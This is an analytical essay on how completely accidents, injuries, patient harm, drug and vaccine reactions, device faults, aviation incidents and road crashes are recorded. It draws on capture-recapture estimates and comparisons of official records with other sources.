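The published article gives a range of 14% to 74% for the flag states, which matches the Chao figures without Greece. It also states that roughly half of all accidents went unreported. This appears to refer to accidents on neither list, which average 52% across the eight flags by Chao's method. The share missing from an authority's own list is higher. For Norway, an estimated 41% of accidents were on neither list, while 62% were missing from the Norwegian authority's list.

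Hassel considered the percentages upper limits because he thought the lists were probably dependent. The press covers serious accidents worldwide, and officials have some contact with the company behind Sea-Web. He couldn't check how much contact, because companies that run commercial databases treat their methods of gathering information as a trade secret. He preferred Chao's estimates because of this probable dependence, but they are least convincing where the lists differ most in size. The British authority had 1,199 accidents of its own and Sea-Web had 172, and that imbalance explains the whole gap between 57% and 39%.

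Other problems make the authorities look worse than they were. Every American entry was a collision or a grounding, and the coast guard's contact couldn't explain why. Sea-Web's fires and machinery failures therefore had no American entries to match, which inflates the estimated American total. Hassel also excluded entries that lacked vital details such as the ship's identification number. If those were a random selection, the estimated total stays about the same, but the authority appears to have recorded fewer accidents than it did. Greece had lost data and used a narrower definition of an accident. Hassel advised readers to rely mainly on the results for Norway, the United Kingdom and Canada.

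He also tried scaling up insurance claims to the size of each fleet. That gave a completeness of 23% for Norway but 160% for Canada, which is impossible, so he treated the method as giving only a rough indication.

The two Norwegian lists together contained 922 different accidents, so if the matching is right, the 596 on the authority's list are at most 65% of the total. This is the firmest result, and it doesn't assume that the lists are independent.

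### Injuries at work in Sweden, 2013

*Organisational factors and under-reporting of occupational injuries in Sweden* (Orellana, Kreshpaj and colleagues, 2021) used much better data. The law requires Swedish employers to report injuries to a national register, while employees can claim directly from AFA, an insurer owned by employers' organisations and trade unions. The register and AFA use the same legal definition of an injury. The researchers matched people by their personal identity numbers and treated reports dated within seven days of each other as the same injury. They acknowledged that seven days was arbitrary, but fewer than 5% of the matched injuries had different dates.

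AFA mainly insures workplaces with union agreements, so they limited the study to the public sector and private companies with at least 50 employees, nearly all of which AFA covers. They left out deaths, commuting injuries, and harm that builds up gradually.

The register had 71,921 injuries and AFA had 42,278, with 30,872 in common. Lincoln-Petersen gives a total of 98,493, so the register was 73% complete and AFA 43%. About 15,000 injuries, or 15%, were on neither list. Hospital records showed how this varied with severity:

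| Care received | Estimated injuries | In the register | In AFA's records | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hospital or specialist visit | 83,991 | 72% | 38% | 17% |
| Outpatient visit only | 13,409 | 74% | 68% | 8% |
| Hospital stay | 1,422 | 80% | 82% | 4% |

AFA's coverage depended heavily on severity, as in the example of the 1,000 incidents, but the register's coverage hardly did, so severity barely distorts this estimate. The three separate totals add up to 98,822, only 329 more than the overall figure. Adjusting for the proportions of women, young people and immigrants in each organisation also made little difference.

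The differences between workplaces were larger. The share of injuries on neither list was 6.5% in public administration and 18.4% in health care. It was 19% in organisations where most employees were women and 13% where most were men. The paper's abstract states that under-reporting was higher in the public sector, but its tables show the reverse: the register had 76% of injuries in the public sector and 70% in private companies.

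The confidence interval for the total is only 98,115 to 98,871, which makes the total look more certain than it is. Orellana and colleagues acknowledged that if an injury on one list was more likely to be on the other, they had underestimated the problem. Such a link seems plausible, since a worker who knows how to claim from AFA may also be more likely to tell the employer. If injuries in AFA's records were 10% more likely than the average injury to be in the register, the true total would be about 108,000 and the register would be 66% complete.

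Small companies are missing as well. Of the injuries on at least one list, the register had 85% of those at private companies with 250 or more employees but only 64% of those at companies with fewer than ten, according to a supplement to the 2021 study. Completeness across all Swedish workplaces was therefore probably below 73%. *Trends in reported occupational injuries due to accidents*, a later Swedish study, nevertheless cites the 73% as if it applied to the whole country.

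## How much of the harm done in medicine is reported?

Hospital staff usually report less than 15% of the harm that record reviewers find. The broadest evidence comes from the United States, where the Office of Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has twice taken a national sample of harmed patients and asked their hospitals whether they had any record of the harm. In 2012 it found that hospital reporting systems had missed 86% of the events, and in 2025 it found that hospitals had missed 49%. The drop may not reflect better reporting, because the second study counted more ways of capturing an event, and for many events the hospitals couldn't tell the inspectors whether they had captured them.

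### Two national samples

HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) used a random sample of 780 Medicare patients whose hospital stays ended in October 2008. Physicians reviewed a patient's records if nurses using an adapted trigger tool saw signs of harm, if a coder found a diagnosis that wasn't present on admission, or if the patient was readmitted within 30 days. They reviewed 420 cases and identified 302 events. They classed 128 as adverse events, most of which prolonged the stay or caused more serious harm, and 174 as temporary harm that needed treatment.

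The inspectors then described each event to the hospital where it happened, asked whether any incident reporting system had captured it, and requested the paperwork if one had. Of the 195 hospitals, 189 replied, covering 293 events. All 189 had a reporting system, but these systems had captured only 40 of the events. The inspectors acknowledged that this count could be too low, because two years had passed and hospitals may have lost some reports or been afraid to release them.

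HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, used the same method to study 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018. Reviewers had found 299 harm events in the patients' records. The inspectors surveyed the hospitals in 2023, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, and 154 hospitals responded about 266 of the events.

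| | Patients discharged October 2008 | Patients discharged October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Events with a reply from the hospital | 293 | 266 |
| Captured | 14% | 35% |
| Not captured | 86% | 49% |
| Status unknown | no such category | 16% |

Hospitals missed half of the 266 events, and the inspectors could confirm that hospitals had captured only 94. The status of the rest was unknown, possibly because the survey came five years after the events. If the events of unknown status divided in the same way as the others, hospitals captured about 42%. Allowing also for the 33 events with no reply, the figure for the sample could be between 31% and 57%.

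The fairer comparison is therefore between 14% and 35% captured, because the first study had no "unknown" category that could have removed events from the 86% not captured. The rise is still large, and too large to be due to chance.

But the two studies defined capture differently. In 2012 the inspectors asked about incident reporting systems, but they defined these fairly broadly, and the documents they collected included infection-tracking logs and minutes of patient safety committees. In 2025 they asked about "incident reporting or other surveillance systems". The three common routes they described were manual review of medical records, real-time monitoring with automated alerts, and incident reports (BenefitsPRO, 2025). Record review had flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time monitoring 40%, according to Fierce Healthcare.

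The safest conclusion from these two studies is that hospitals now have some record of more of the harm they do. We can't tell whether their staff report more of it. If those two percentages don't overlap, every other route, including staff reports, accounts for about six of the 266 events, or 2%. Staff reporting would then have got worse since 2008, while hospitals became much better at finding harm in other ways. But the percentages may overlap, because an event can come to light by more than one route, and a reviewer who finds harm in a chart may then file an incident report about it.

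HHS OIG has described the change in two ways. In its companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), it wrote that the new figure "suggests improvement". Two months later, in its overview *Adverse Events*, it called the results similar to those of a decade before, but said hospitals may have become better at capturing harm.

### What hospitals don't count as harm

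For each event missing from the reporting systems in 2012, the inspectors asked the hospital's administrators why. The administrators thought that staff hadn't regarded most of the missing events as reportable. These made up 62% of all events, both reported and missing. Often nobody had made a visible error, or the harm was a known side effect, minor or common. The other missing events, 25% of all events, were of a kind that staff usually reported.

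The reasons in 2025 were similar. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, the missed events break down as follows:

- 46% were not harm in the eyes of the staff, who saw them as known complications or side effects.
- 20% were hard to tell apart from the patient's illness.
- 16% were of a kind that the hospital didn't normally record (Fierce Healthcare gives 18%). Several hospitals required staff to record only serious injuries and deaths.
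- 8% should have been captured, by the hospital's own account.
- 4% came to light after the patient had gone home.

These answers show how little hospitals could gain by getting staff to follow the existing rules. In 2012, if staff had reported every event of a kind they usually reported, the capture rate would have gone from 14% to 38%. In 2025, adding the 8% that hospitals admitted they should have caught would raise it from 35% to only about 39%. To get much beyond that, hospitals would have to change what they regard as harm. (The administrators were explaining other people's behaviour years afterwards, so these percentages are rough.)

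The American data don't show that hospitals are more likely to capture severe events than minor ones, although severe cases are more likely to get through in the model of successive filters from workplace injuries. In 2012 the inspectors found no significant difference in how often hospitals captured adverse events and temporary harm, and staff had reported only 2 of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. The unreported deaths included one from septic shock and four from bleeding caused by blood thinners. In 2025, hospitals were again no more likely to capture the more severe events.

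Whether the event looks like an incident seems to matter more. Staff in the 2012 sample had reported every patient fall but only 1 of 17 events related to catheters, such as infections. A fall happens at a definite moment, and hospitals have trained their nurses to report it. A blood clot or an infection develops over days, while several people look after the patient, and can easily be mistaken for part of the illness. Some administrators worried that this bias skews prevention work towards falls. In 2025 hospitals were also more likely to miss harm from surgery and other procedures. Teaching hospitals missed 62% of events, compared with 46% at other hospitals, and HHS OIG suggested this was because they provide more complex care.

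Definitions also differ between hospitals, so the same event may be reportable in one and not in another. In 2012 HHS OIG recommended that the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) draw up a list of potentially reportable events. In 2025 it asked them to agree on common definitions and a classification of harm. Both agencies accepted this, but HHS OIG still lists it as unimplemented. The office had also recommended that CMS make hospital surveyors prioritize the rule requiring hospitals to track harm. That recommendation was closed in November 2025 without CMS having acted on it.

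### From the hospital to the regulator

Hospitals may record an event internally without reporting it to anyone outside. According to the companion memo, CMS or state rules required the hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events, and the hospitals had reported 5.

Nine of the 15 events were infections that CMS wanted in a national tracking system, and hospitals had reported four of them. State law covered eight events, including two of the infections, and hospitals had reported only one, a case of excessive bleeding that left the patient with permanent brain injury. The other seven included two deaths and two cases of permanent harm. One of the patients who died had dying intestinal tissue and had waited five days for surgery.

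Some of these failures were disagreements about the rules. One hospital left out a *Clostridioides difficile* infection because staff believed the patient had arrived with it, but the inspectors' physicians found that it had developed more than three days after admission. The inspectors also counted "don't know" as "not reported", so more than five events may have been reported. The reporting rate of one third is also very uncertain because it is based on only 15 events.

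The 5 out of 15 does not show that reporting has improved, because the newer memo starts from events that hospitals had already captured. In the earlier sample, state rules covered 35 of the 293 events, and hospitals had reported only 3 events to the states. The hospitals' own systems had missed most of the reportable events that never reached the states, according to HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting*.

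Hospitals can also share reports voluntarily with patient safety organisations, which analyse them under protection from lawsuits and can pass anonymised data to a national database. According to HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), only 3 to 13 of these organisations contributed data each year from 2010 to 2022, although there were 108 of them in 2023. The database therefore contains only a small, self-selected part of what hospitals have recorded.

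### Hospitals in other countries

Studies in other countries have mostly looked at reports from staff, and have found an even smaller share of harm reported than the 14% in the first American study. In *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital*, Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues (2014) applied a trigger tool to 960 admissions from 2009 to 2012 at the university hospital in Linköping, Sweden. They found 271 adverse events, of which staff had reported 6.3%, or about 17.

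Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011) examined whether patients report the harm that staff don't, in *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported by patients and healthcare professionals*. They took 498 adverse events from a review of 5,375 records at 14 Dutch hospitals and searched for each one in informal complaints, formal complaints, legal claims and staff incident reports. Only 18 (3.6%) appeared in any of the four. Complaints and claims added little to the staff reports, presumably because patients often don't know that their care harmed them.

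*Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents in an NHS hospital* (Sari, Sheldon and colleagues, 2007) counted incidents at one large hospital in England, whether or not they caused harm. Among 1,006 admissions, it found 324 incidents: 270 in the case notes only, 21 in the reporting system only and 33 in both. The reporting system contained 33 of the 303 incidents found in the case notes, or 11%. The review of case notes missed 21 of the 54 incidents that staff had reported, or 39%. By the Lincoln-Petersen formula, the total would be about 496 incidents, of which about 172 were in neither source.

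The English reporting system did worse when the researchers considered only harm. Incidents harmed patients in 110 admissions, and the reporting system identified six of these (5%). The case notes identified all 110, so the incidents found only in staff reports were all harmless. This again contradicts the idea that staff filter out minor events and report the bad ones.

These three studies don't show whether staff failed to notice the events or noticed and didn't report them. *What are incident reports telling us?* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2015) separated the two for medication errors at two Australian hospitals. An audit of 3,291 patient records found 12,567 prescribing errors, of which about 1 in 800 had an incident report. Most of these errors were unlikely to hurt anyone, but 539 could have. The records contained evidence, such as a pharmacist's correction to the prescription,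 that staff had detected 118 of the 539 (22%). Staff had reported 7, which is 6% of those they detected and 1.3% of the 539.

Staff missed most of the dangerous errors and rarely reported the ones they detected. If they had reported every dangerous error they detected, 78% of the 539 would still have gone unreported. If they had detected all 539 but reported the same share of detected errors as before, the hospitals would have received about 32 reports. The researchers also watched nurses give 7,451 doses and saw at least one error in 27% of them. None of those errors led to an incident report.

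The percentages from Sweden, the Netherlands, England and Australia can't be used to rank the four countries, because each team looked for different things. The number of reports can't be used to rank hospitals either. Westbrook and colleagues concluded that reports didn't reflect how many medication errors occurred or what kinds they were.

### Reactions to drugs

Doctors, patients and manufacturers also send reports about products directly to regulators. These *spontaneous reports* face an extra obstacle, because someone has to suspect that the product caused the problem. If a patient has a heart attack while taking a painkiller, for example, the heart attack may be unrelated to the drug, so nobody may suspect a link.

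*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had compared spontaneous reports with a fuller count of adverse drug reactions. The median study found that 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. General practitioners seemed to report somewhat more of the serious reactions. In five general practice studies, the median was 95% unreported for all reactions and 80% for the more severe ones. In five hospital studies, the median was 95% even for the more severe reactions. Reporting was a little better in studies of a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, where a median of 85% went unreported.

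The share of reactions that go unreported varied too much between studies for the 94% to apply to drugs in general, although people often use it to scale up the number of reports. At 94%, a drug with 100 reports would have caused about 1,700 reactions. At 82% the total would be about 560, and at 98% it would be 5,000. Half of the studies found rates outside that range.

### Reactions to vaccines

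Completeness can vary widely within a single system, such as the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). *The reporting sensitivities of two passive surveillance systems for vaccine adverse events* (Rosenthal and Chen, 1995) used the known risk per dose and the number of doses to estimate the expected number of cases of each reaction, then compared this with the number of reports. *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) for anaphylaxis and for Guillain-Barré syndrome* (Miller, McNeil and colleagues, 2020) compared reporting rates with rates from studies of patients' medical records. *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (Verstraeten, Baughman and colleagues, 2001) used capture-recapture for intussusception, a bowel obstruction in infants that an early rotavirus vaccine could cause.

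| Event | Estimated share reported to VAERS |
|---|---|
| Paralytic polio after oral polio vaccine | about 70% |
| Intussusception after rotavirus vaccine | 47% |
| Anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction (seven vaccines) | 13% to 76%, depending on the vaccine |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder (three vaccines) | 12% to 64%, depending on the vaccine |
| Rash after measles, mumps and rubella vaccine | less than 1% |

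Severity clearly matters here, unlike in the hospital studies. Hardly anyone reports a rash, but a doctor who sees a case of polio will look for the cause, because the disease is unmistakable, very rare in a vaccinated country and a known risk of the oral vaccine. Severity can't be the only influence, though, because anaphylaxis is always dangerous and the estimates for it still differ almost sixfold between vaccines. Some of that difference may be error, since anaphylaxis after vaccination is so rare that even large studies find few cases.

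Critics of vaccines often cite a claim that fewer than 1% of vaccine adverse events are reported to VAERS. It comes from a 2010 project report by Lazarus and colleagues, *Electronic Support for Public Health–Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System*. The claim could well be true of all reactions together, since most are sore arms, mild fevers and rashes. But multiplying the reported cases of a severe reaction by 100 to estimate the true total gives a number that is far too high.

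### Faults in medical devices

The main American source for devices is the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database (MAUDE), run by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Nobody has a good estimate of its completeness. In 1986 Congress's General Accounting Office found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that more serious problems were less likely to be reported. The law did not yet require hospitals to report, so the finding may be a poor guide to current reporting. Researchers can measure how late reports are much more easily, because manufacturers have to state when they learned of an event.

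Once a medical device manufacturer learns of a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either, it normally has 30 days to report the event. In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025), Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues checked more than four million reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers sent 71% of them within 30 days, 4.5% between one and six months, and 9.1% after more than six months. The rest had missing or impossible dates, so it is unknown whether they were late. Three manufacturers accounted for over half of the late reports.

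Any study of completeness counts a late report, but surgeons still using the device go without its information for six months or more. Late reports can also mislead people who examine the database. If a manufacturer sends a year's reports in one batch, a constant problem looks like a sudden outbreak.

For about twenty years, the FDA let certain manufacturers send summaries of well-known problems in place of individual reports, and kept the summaries in separate files outside MAUDE, its public database. Jewett (2019) reported in *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused by Scores of Medical Devices*, for Kaiser Health News, that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into these files since 2016. In 2016, MAUDE received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the hidden files received nearly 10,000 reports of stapler malfunctions.

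A search for staplers in MAUDE that year would have found less than 1% of the malfunctions that manufacturers had reported to the FDA. The manufacturers had filed their reports and the FDA had them on record, so this was not underreporting in the usual sense. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released data on more than 5.7 million incidents. Manufacturers can still summarise many kinds of malfunction, but the summaries now appear in MAUDE. One entry may stand for hundreds of malfunctions, so counting entries still gives too low a number.

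### How publicity changes reporting

News coverage can greatly increase reports about a product that has not changed, because thousands of people learn at once what to suspect. By early July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception after the rotavirus vaccine. That month the US health authorities announced a possible link and advised doctors to stop using the vaccine. *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (Zanardi, Haber and colleagues, 2001) reports 98 confirmed cases by the end of the year. Few infants can have been vaccinated after the announcement, so most of the additional reports must have concerned children vaccinated earlier. The announcement made the record more complete, and the 47% in the table might have been much lower without it.

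The vaccine was to blame in that case, but publicity also produces reports when the product probably isn't. In 2007 the manufacturer of a thyroid drug used in New Zealand changed the tablets' inactive ingredients and appearance, but not the active ingredient. *Thyroxine: anatomy of a health scare* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009) found that the country's monitoring centre had received 14 reports about the drug in some 30 years. After the change, and heavy media coverage of complaints about it, the centre received more than 1,400 in 18 months. No doubt many patients had the headaches and tiredness they described, but these symptoms are common, and patients now had a reason to connect them with the tablets.

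Official warnings don't reliably increase reporting. In *Stimulated Reporting*, Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014) compared reports to the FDA before and after its drug safety alerts and generally found little sign of a surge. Alerts that only specialists read probably prompt far fewer reports than weeks of television coverage.

Publicity can discourage reporting when the published numbers reflect on whoever files the reports. Medicare publishes rates of serious falls for nursing homes and home health agencies, calculated from their own reports. HHS OIG found in 2025 that nursing homes had failed to report 43% of the falls that caused major injury and put a Medicare resident in hospital. In 2023 it found that home health agencies had failed to report more than half of such falls among their patients. The agencies with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report a fall,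 so a family that chose an agency for its low rate may have chosen one that reported fewer of its falls.

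## How complete are the records in aviation, railways, roads and workplaces?

Most estimates for transport and work suggest that official records include between a third and three quarters of events. The figures are harder to compare than those from hospitals, because a crash or a fall at work leaves no equivalent of a patient's chart. Researchers have had to rely on surveys, other organisations' lists and sometimes only a ratio that looked implausible.

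### Aircraft accidents

Most accidents involving large commercial aircraft become known, but many never get a published explanation. The Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, makes the country where an accident happens responsible for investigating it. According to the International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2023), the airlines' trade body, that country must send a preliminary report to the UN's aviation agency within 30 days and publish a final report as soon as possible and within 12 months. If the final report takes longer, the country must publish an interim statement every year.

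IATA keeps its own list of commercial accidents and checks how many have a final report. It has published several versions of the result:

| Accidents of | Date of the count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2022 | June 2023 | 96 of 214 investigations (45%) met the treaty's requirements |
| 2018–2023 | June 2024 | fewer than 49% had a final report |
| 2018–2023 | July 2025 | 57% of 269 had a final report |
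| 2019–2023 | March 2026 | 63% of 203 had a completed report |

The two middle rows come from IATA (2024) and *Driving Safety*, a paper IATA wrote with the aircraft manufacturers' association (ICCAIA) and the pilots' association (IFALPA). Both rows cover the same years, so part of the gap between them is due to delay in publishing reports. If both counts used the same list, about 20 more reports appeared in the 13 months between them. Delay also matters in itself, because only 31 of the 214 investigations in the earliest count produced a report within a year.

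The newest figure is from IATA (2026), and IFALPA's *Infographic* (2026) gives the number of accidents it is based on. The figure varies by region, from 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States and 78% in North America to 19% in Africa. *Driving Safety* attributes the failures mainly to a lack of money, expertise and well-trained investigators. It also warns of conflicts of interest where investigators answer to a ministry or to the aviation regulator. Missing reports also make the statistics less reliable. IATA files a case under "other end state" when it can't tell what kind of accident occurred, often for lack of information, and African airlines account for most of those cases since 2018.

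These percentages are not capture rates. As Kolomiiets (2026) points out in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus*, they cover only accidents that IATA already knows about, and an accident without a final report can still enter a database through a preliminary report or a news story. Kolomiiets merged records from 128 sources into a list of 279,485 accidents and incidents, of which 10,757 appeared in the files of more than one authority. He chose not to try capture-recapture because the worldwide compilations that might have served as an independent list were already part of the merged one. His list also reflects the practices of the authorities that publish most, and four sets of American files supply 61% of its source records.

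Inflation has widened IATA's definition of an accident. The definition includes damage that costs more than $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower, and IATA hasn't adjusted the $1 million for inflation since 2005. Repairs that would have cost less than the limit twenty years ago now make an event an accident.

### What pilots report to NASA

ASRS, NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation incidents less serious than accidents, is very large, but nobody knows how complete it is. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 request for permission to keep collecting the reports, estimates that about 126,000 will arrive each year. Airlines forward 107,100 of these (85%) from their own reporting systems, and individuals send the rest directly. The total can therefore rise when another airline starts forwarding its reports, even if its pilots fly no differently and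 report no more often.

The FAA advises against using reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to work out how common different events are or whether they are increasing. Some staff have never heard of ASRS, willingness to report differs between parts of the industry, and people decide whether to report partly by how serious an event seemed. Some also file to reduce the blame for breaking a rule, though the FAA thinks this is becoming less common. Because of these reports, the files probably contain too many rule violations relative to hazards for which nobody expected to be punished.

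ASRS is much better at revealing that a particular hazard exists. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives the example of an alert about a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. The pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for the pattern. The responsible FAA office confirmed the error in 2023 and arranged a correction.

A survey of pilots could in principle estimate the total number of incidents, including those never reported to ASRS. NASA once ran such a survey, called NAOMS, but a committee of the National Academies found no evidence that the team had planned how to analyse the data or checked early results for problems. The committee recommended that nobody use the public data to calculate rates or trends, so the share of incidents reported to ASRS is still unknown.

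### Bird strikes

Among aviation incidents, bird strikes have the best estimate of how many are reported. Pilots, mechanics, controllers and airport staff can report a collision with an animal to the FAA's National Wildlife Strike Database, and reporting is largely voluntary. In a study for the FAA, wildlife specialist Richard Dolbeer estimated that the database contained 47% of strikes from 2009 to 2013, up from 42% in the previous five years, according to Avionics Today (2015).

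The number of reports grew from 1,851 in 1990 to 11,399 in 2013. If 47% of strikes were reported, there were about 24,000 strikes in 2013. The FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025) counts 22,372 reports in 2024, nearly as many as the estimated total number of strikes in 2013. The increase in reports probably reflects both more complete reporting and more strikes, because the populations of many large birds have grown.

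The damage figures help to separate the two explanations, because damage needs repairing, which makes those strikes harder to ignore. Strikes with damage rose from 340 in 1990 to a peak of 764 in 2000, then fell to 605 in 2013 (AIN, 2015), while the total kept climbing. The share of reports that mention damage fell from 18% in 1995 to 4% in 2024. The average weight of the birds also fell by 64% between 2000 and 2024, which the FAA takes as a sign that people now report strikes with small birds that they would once have ignored.

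This reasoning isn't conclusive. Airports have spent the same decades driving large birds away, so the actual share of strikes that cause damage may have fallen along with the reported share. At airports certified for passenger flights, the rate of damaging strikes below 1,500 feet has been stable since 2000, but it has risen above that height, where most airport wildlife control doesn't reach, and at small airports used mainly by private aircraft.

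Dolbeer concluded that the FAA didn't need to make reporting compulsory, because it had enough reports to follow national trends. That seems right for damaging strikes, but less so for the total number of strikes. If the share of strikes reported rose from 42% to 47%, the number of reports would rise by 12% even if aircraft hit as many birds as before.

### Railways

On Britain's railways, a similar comparison of serious and minor events pointed to missing reports. Regulations known as RIDDOR require British employers to report deaths, certain serious injuries and injuries that keep someone off their normal work for more than seven days (three until 2012). The rules apply to Network Rail, which owns and maintains most of the track, and to the contractors who do much of the work.

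In January 2011 the Rail Safety and Standards Board, the industry's safety body, published an independent review of these reports. The review estimated that 500 to 600 reportable lost-time injuries had gone unreported over five years, many of them among contractors' staff. Part of the evidence was that the records contained too few lost-time injuries relative to major ones. Major injuries such as broken bones are hard to conceal, and track work that causes them should also cause a larger number of sprains and bruises bad enough to keep people at home.

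The ratio is easy to calculate because it doesn't require a second list of injuries for comparison. But it gives only a rough estimate, because the true ratio depends on the type of work. It also fails if employers hide major injuries as well, since hiding half of the major injuries and half of the less serious ones would leave the ratio unchanged.

NASA runs a confidential scheme, similar to ASRS, for reporting close calls on American railways. The scheme is expected to receive about 4,000 reports a year. The lower number than aviation's 126,000 doesn't mean that trains have fewer close calls, because railways join by agreement with the regulator and none forwards reports from its own system.

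### Roads

Police records are the usual source for road crashes, and they miss many of the less serious ones. In *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019* (Blincoe and colleagues, 2023), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that police have no report for about 60% of crashes that damage only property and 32% of crashes that injure someone. These figures come from a telephone survey that asked people about their crashes and whether the police knew of them. Respondents may be reluctant to admit to a crash they should have reported.

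Hospital records avoid that difficulty for people hurt badly enough to be admitted. In *Missing Cyclists* (2003), Langley, Dow and colleagues searched New Zealand police crash records for cyclists admitted to hospital after crashing on a public road, and found only 22% of them. Even among cyclists whose crash involved a motor vehicle, they found only 54%. Some of the others may have been in the police records under details that didn't match, but the matching would have to be very poor to explain most of the gap.

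These omissions now matter when judging self-driving cars. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of such cars, including many minor ones, and the cars' sensors record contacts that a human driver might not notice. Comparing these nearly complete reports with partial police records of human crashes would make self-driving cars look worse than they are.

Researchers at Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, correct for this in their comparisons of injury crashes by raising the human rate:

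corrected rate = police-reported rate ÷ (1 − share unreported)

A national survey estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so the usual correction divides the human crash rate by 0.68, which increases it by 47%. For crashes that damage only property, the same method would multiply the rate by 2.5. The correction is reasonable, but it applies a national figure to particular cities. If only 20% of injury crashes in a city went unreported, the right increase would be 25%, and the usual correction would make human drivers there look about 18% more dangerous than they are.

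Waymo's researchers don't apply the correction to crashes that cause serious injuries or set off an airbag, which the police presumably record more completely. Those comparisons are therefore more trustworthy, but such crashes are rarer, so it takes many more miles to accumulate enough of them. The companies' own reports also need checking. Cruise, a former competitor, didn't mention in its account of a 2023 crash that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

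### Workplaces

The main American count of injuries at work is the annual survey by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues (2006), in *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?*, matched the survey's cases in Michigan from 1999 to 2001 with workers' compensation claims and other state records. The survey had missed 61% of the cases in the combined records. Capture-recapture analysis, which also estimates the cases missing from every source, raised the estimate to as much as 68%.

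The Michigan result is far worse than the 60% capture rate in the semiconductor industry or the 73% completeness of the Swedish injury register. The Michigan study covered employers of every kind and included illnesses, which are easier to overlook than injuries, whereas semiconductor plants tend to be large and well organised. The Michigan study is also more than twenty years old, so its findings may not apply to the survey today.

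In Britain, employers' RIDDOR reports can be compared with the Labour Force Survey, which asks a large sample of households about injuries at work. According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, employers reported 59,219 non-fatal injuries in 2024/25, while the survey estimated that about 680,000 workers were injured. Most of those workers were back at work within a week, so their employers did not have to report their injuries, and the ratio of the two figures, 9%, understates how complete the reports are. HSE estimates that employers report about half of the injuries they are legally required to report. It thinks reporting by the self-employed is much lower.

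The survey relies on people's memories, but it doesn't depend on the employer, which is its great advantage over a second list that the employer also helps compile.

### Comparing the fields

| Record | Compared with | Share in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Final reports on commercial air accidents, 2018–2023 | IATA's list of accidents | 57% |
| US bird strikes, 2009–2013 | Dolbeer's estimate of all strikes | 47% |
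| US police reports, injury crashes | Telephone survey | 68% |
| US police reports, damage-only crashes | Telephone survey | 40% |
| New Zealand police reports, cyclists in hospital | Hospital admissions | 22% |
| US injury survey, Michigan | Compensation claims and other state records | 32% to 39% |
| British employers' reports | Labour Force Survey | about 50% |

The fields differ too much in their definitions and reference standards to be ranked by completeness, but comparisons within a field give some idea of what makes a record more complete.

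In most of these fields, more severe incidents are recorded more completely. Police know of a larger share of injury crashes than of crashes that only damage vehicles, and the growth in bird strike reports has come mostly from harmless strikes that people used to ignore. The effect can be weak, though. The Swedish register was only slightly more complete for injuries that led to a hospital stay than for milder ones, Norway's labour inspectors missed about 30% of the known deaths at work, and American hospitals were no better at capturing severe harm than minor harm. The New Zealand cyclists fit the pattern especially poorly, since all of them were hurt badly enough to be admitted to hospital. My best explanation is that severity matters mainly when it brings in the people who keep the records. Police attend a fatal crash, but a cyclist who breaks a hip on an empty road needs only an ambulance.

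There is less evidence about automatic recording. Evidence from self-driving cars suggests that sensors can detect very minor crashes that would otherwise go unreported, but none of these studies compared similar vehicles with and without sensors. Large airliners all carry flight recorders, yet more than four in ten accidents still had no final report when IATA counted in 2025. A recorder preserves evidence, but a final report also depends on the country having investigators and the ministry publishing their findings.

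Reporting also seems to be more complete when a second party has its own record. Police had records of 54% of the cyclists' crashes that involved a motor vehicle, so they must have had below 22% of those that didn't. A driver might also call the police, and an insurer may want a police report. But in Michigan the compensation system held many injuries that never reached the national survey, and a commercial database had 326 ship accidents that the Norwegian maritime authority lacked. Researchers used those second records to find the gaps years later, but nobody had used them to fill the gaps at the time.

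## What happens to near misses?

Most near misses leave no record unless somebody chooses to make one. Accidents usually leave evidence outside the reporting system, because injured workers see a doctor or claim compensation and damaged ships go in for repair. When a crane drops a load a metre from a worker, nobody needs treatment and no insurer hears about it. By the next shift, the only evidence may be the memories of two or three people. In the English hospital study, all the incidents that staff had reported but reviewers couldn't find in the case notes were harmless.

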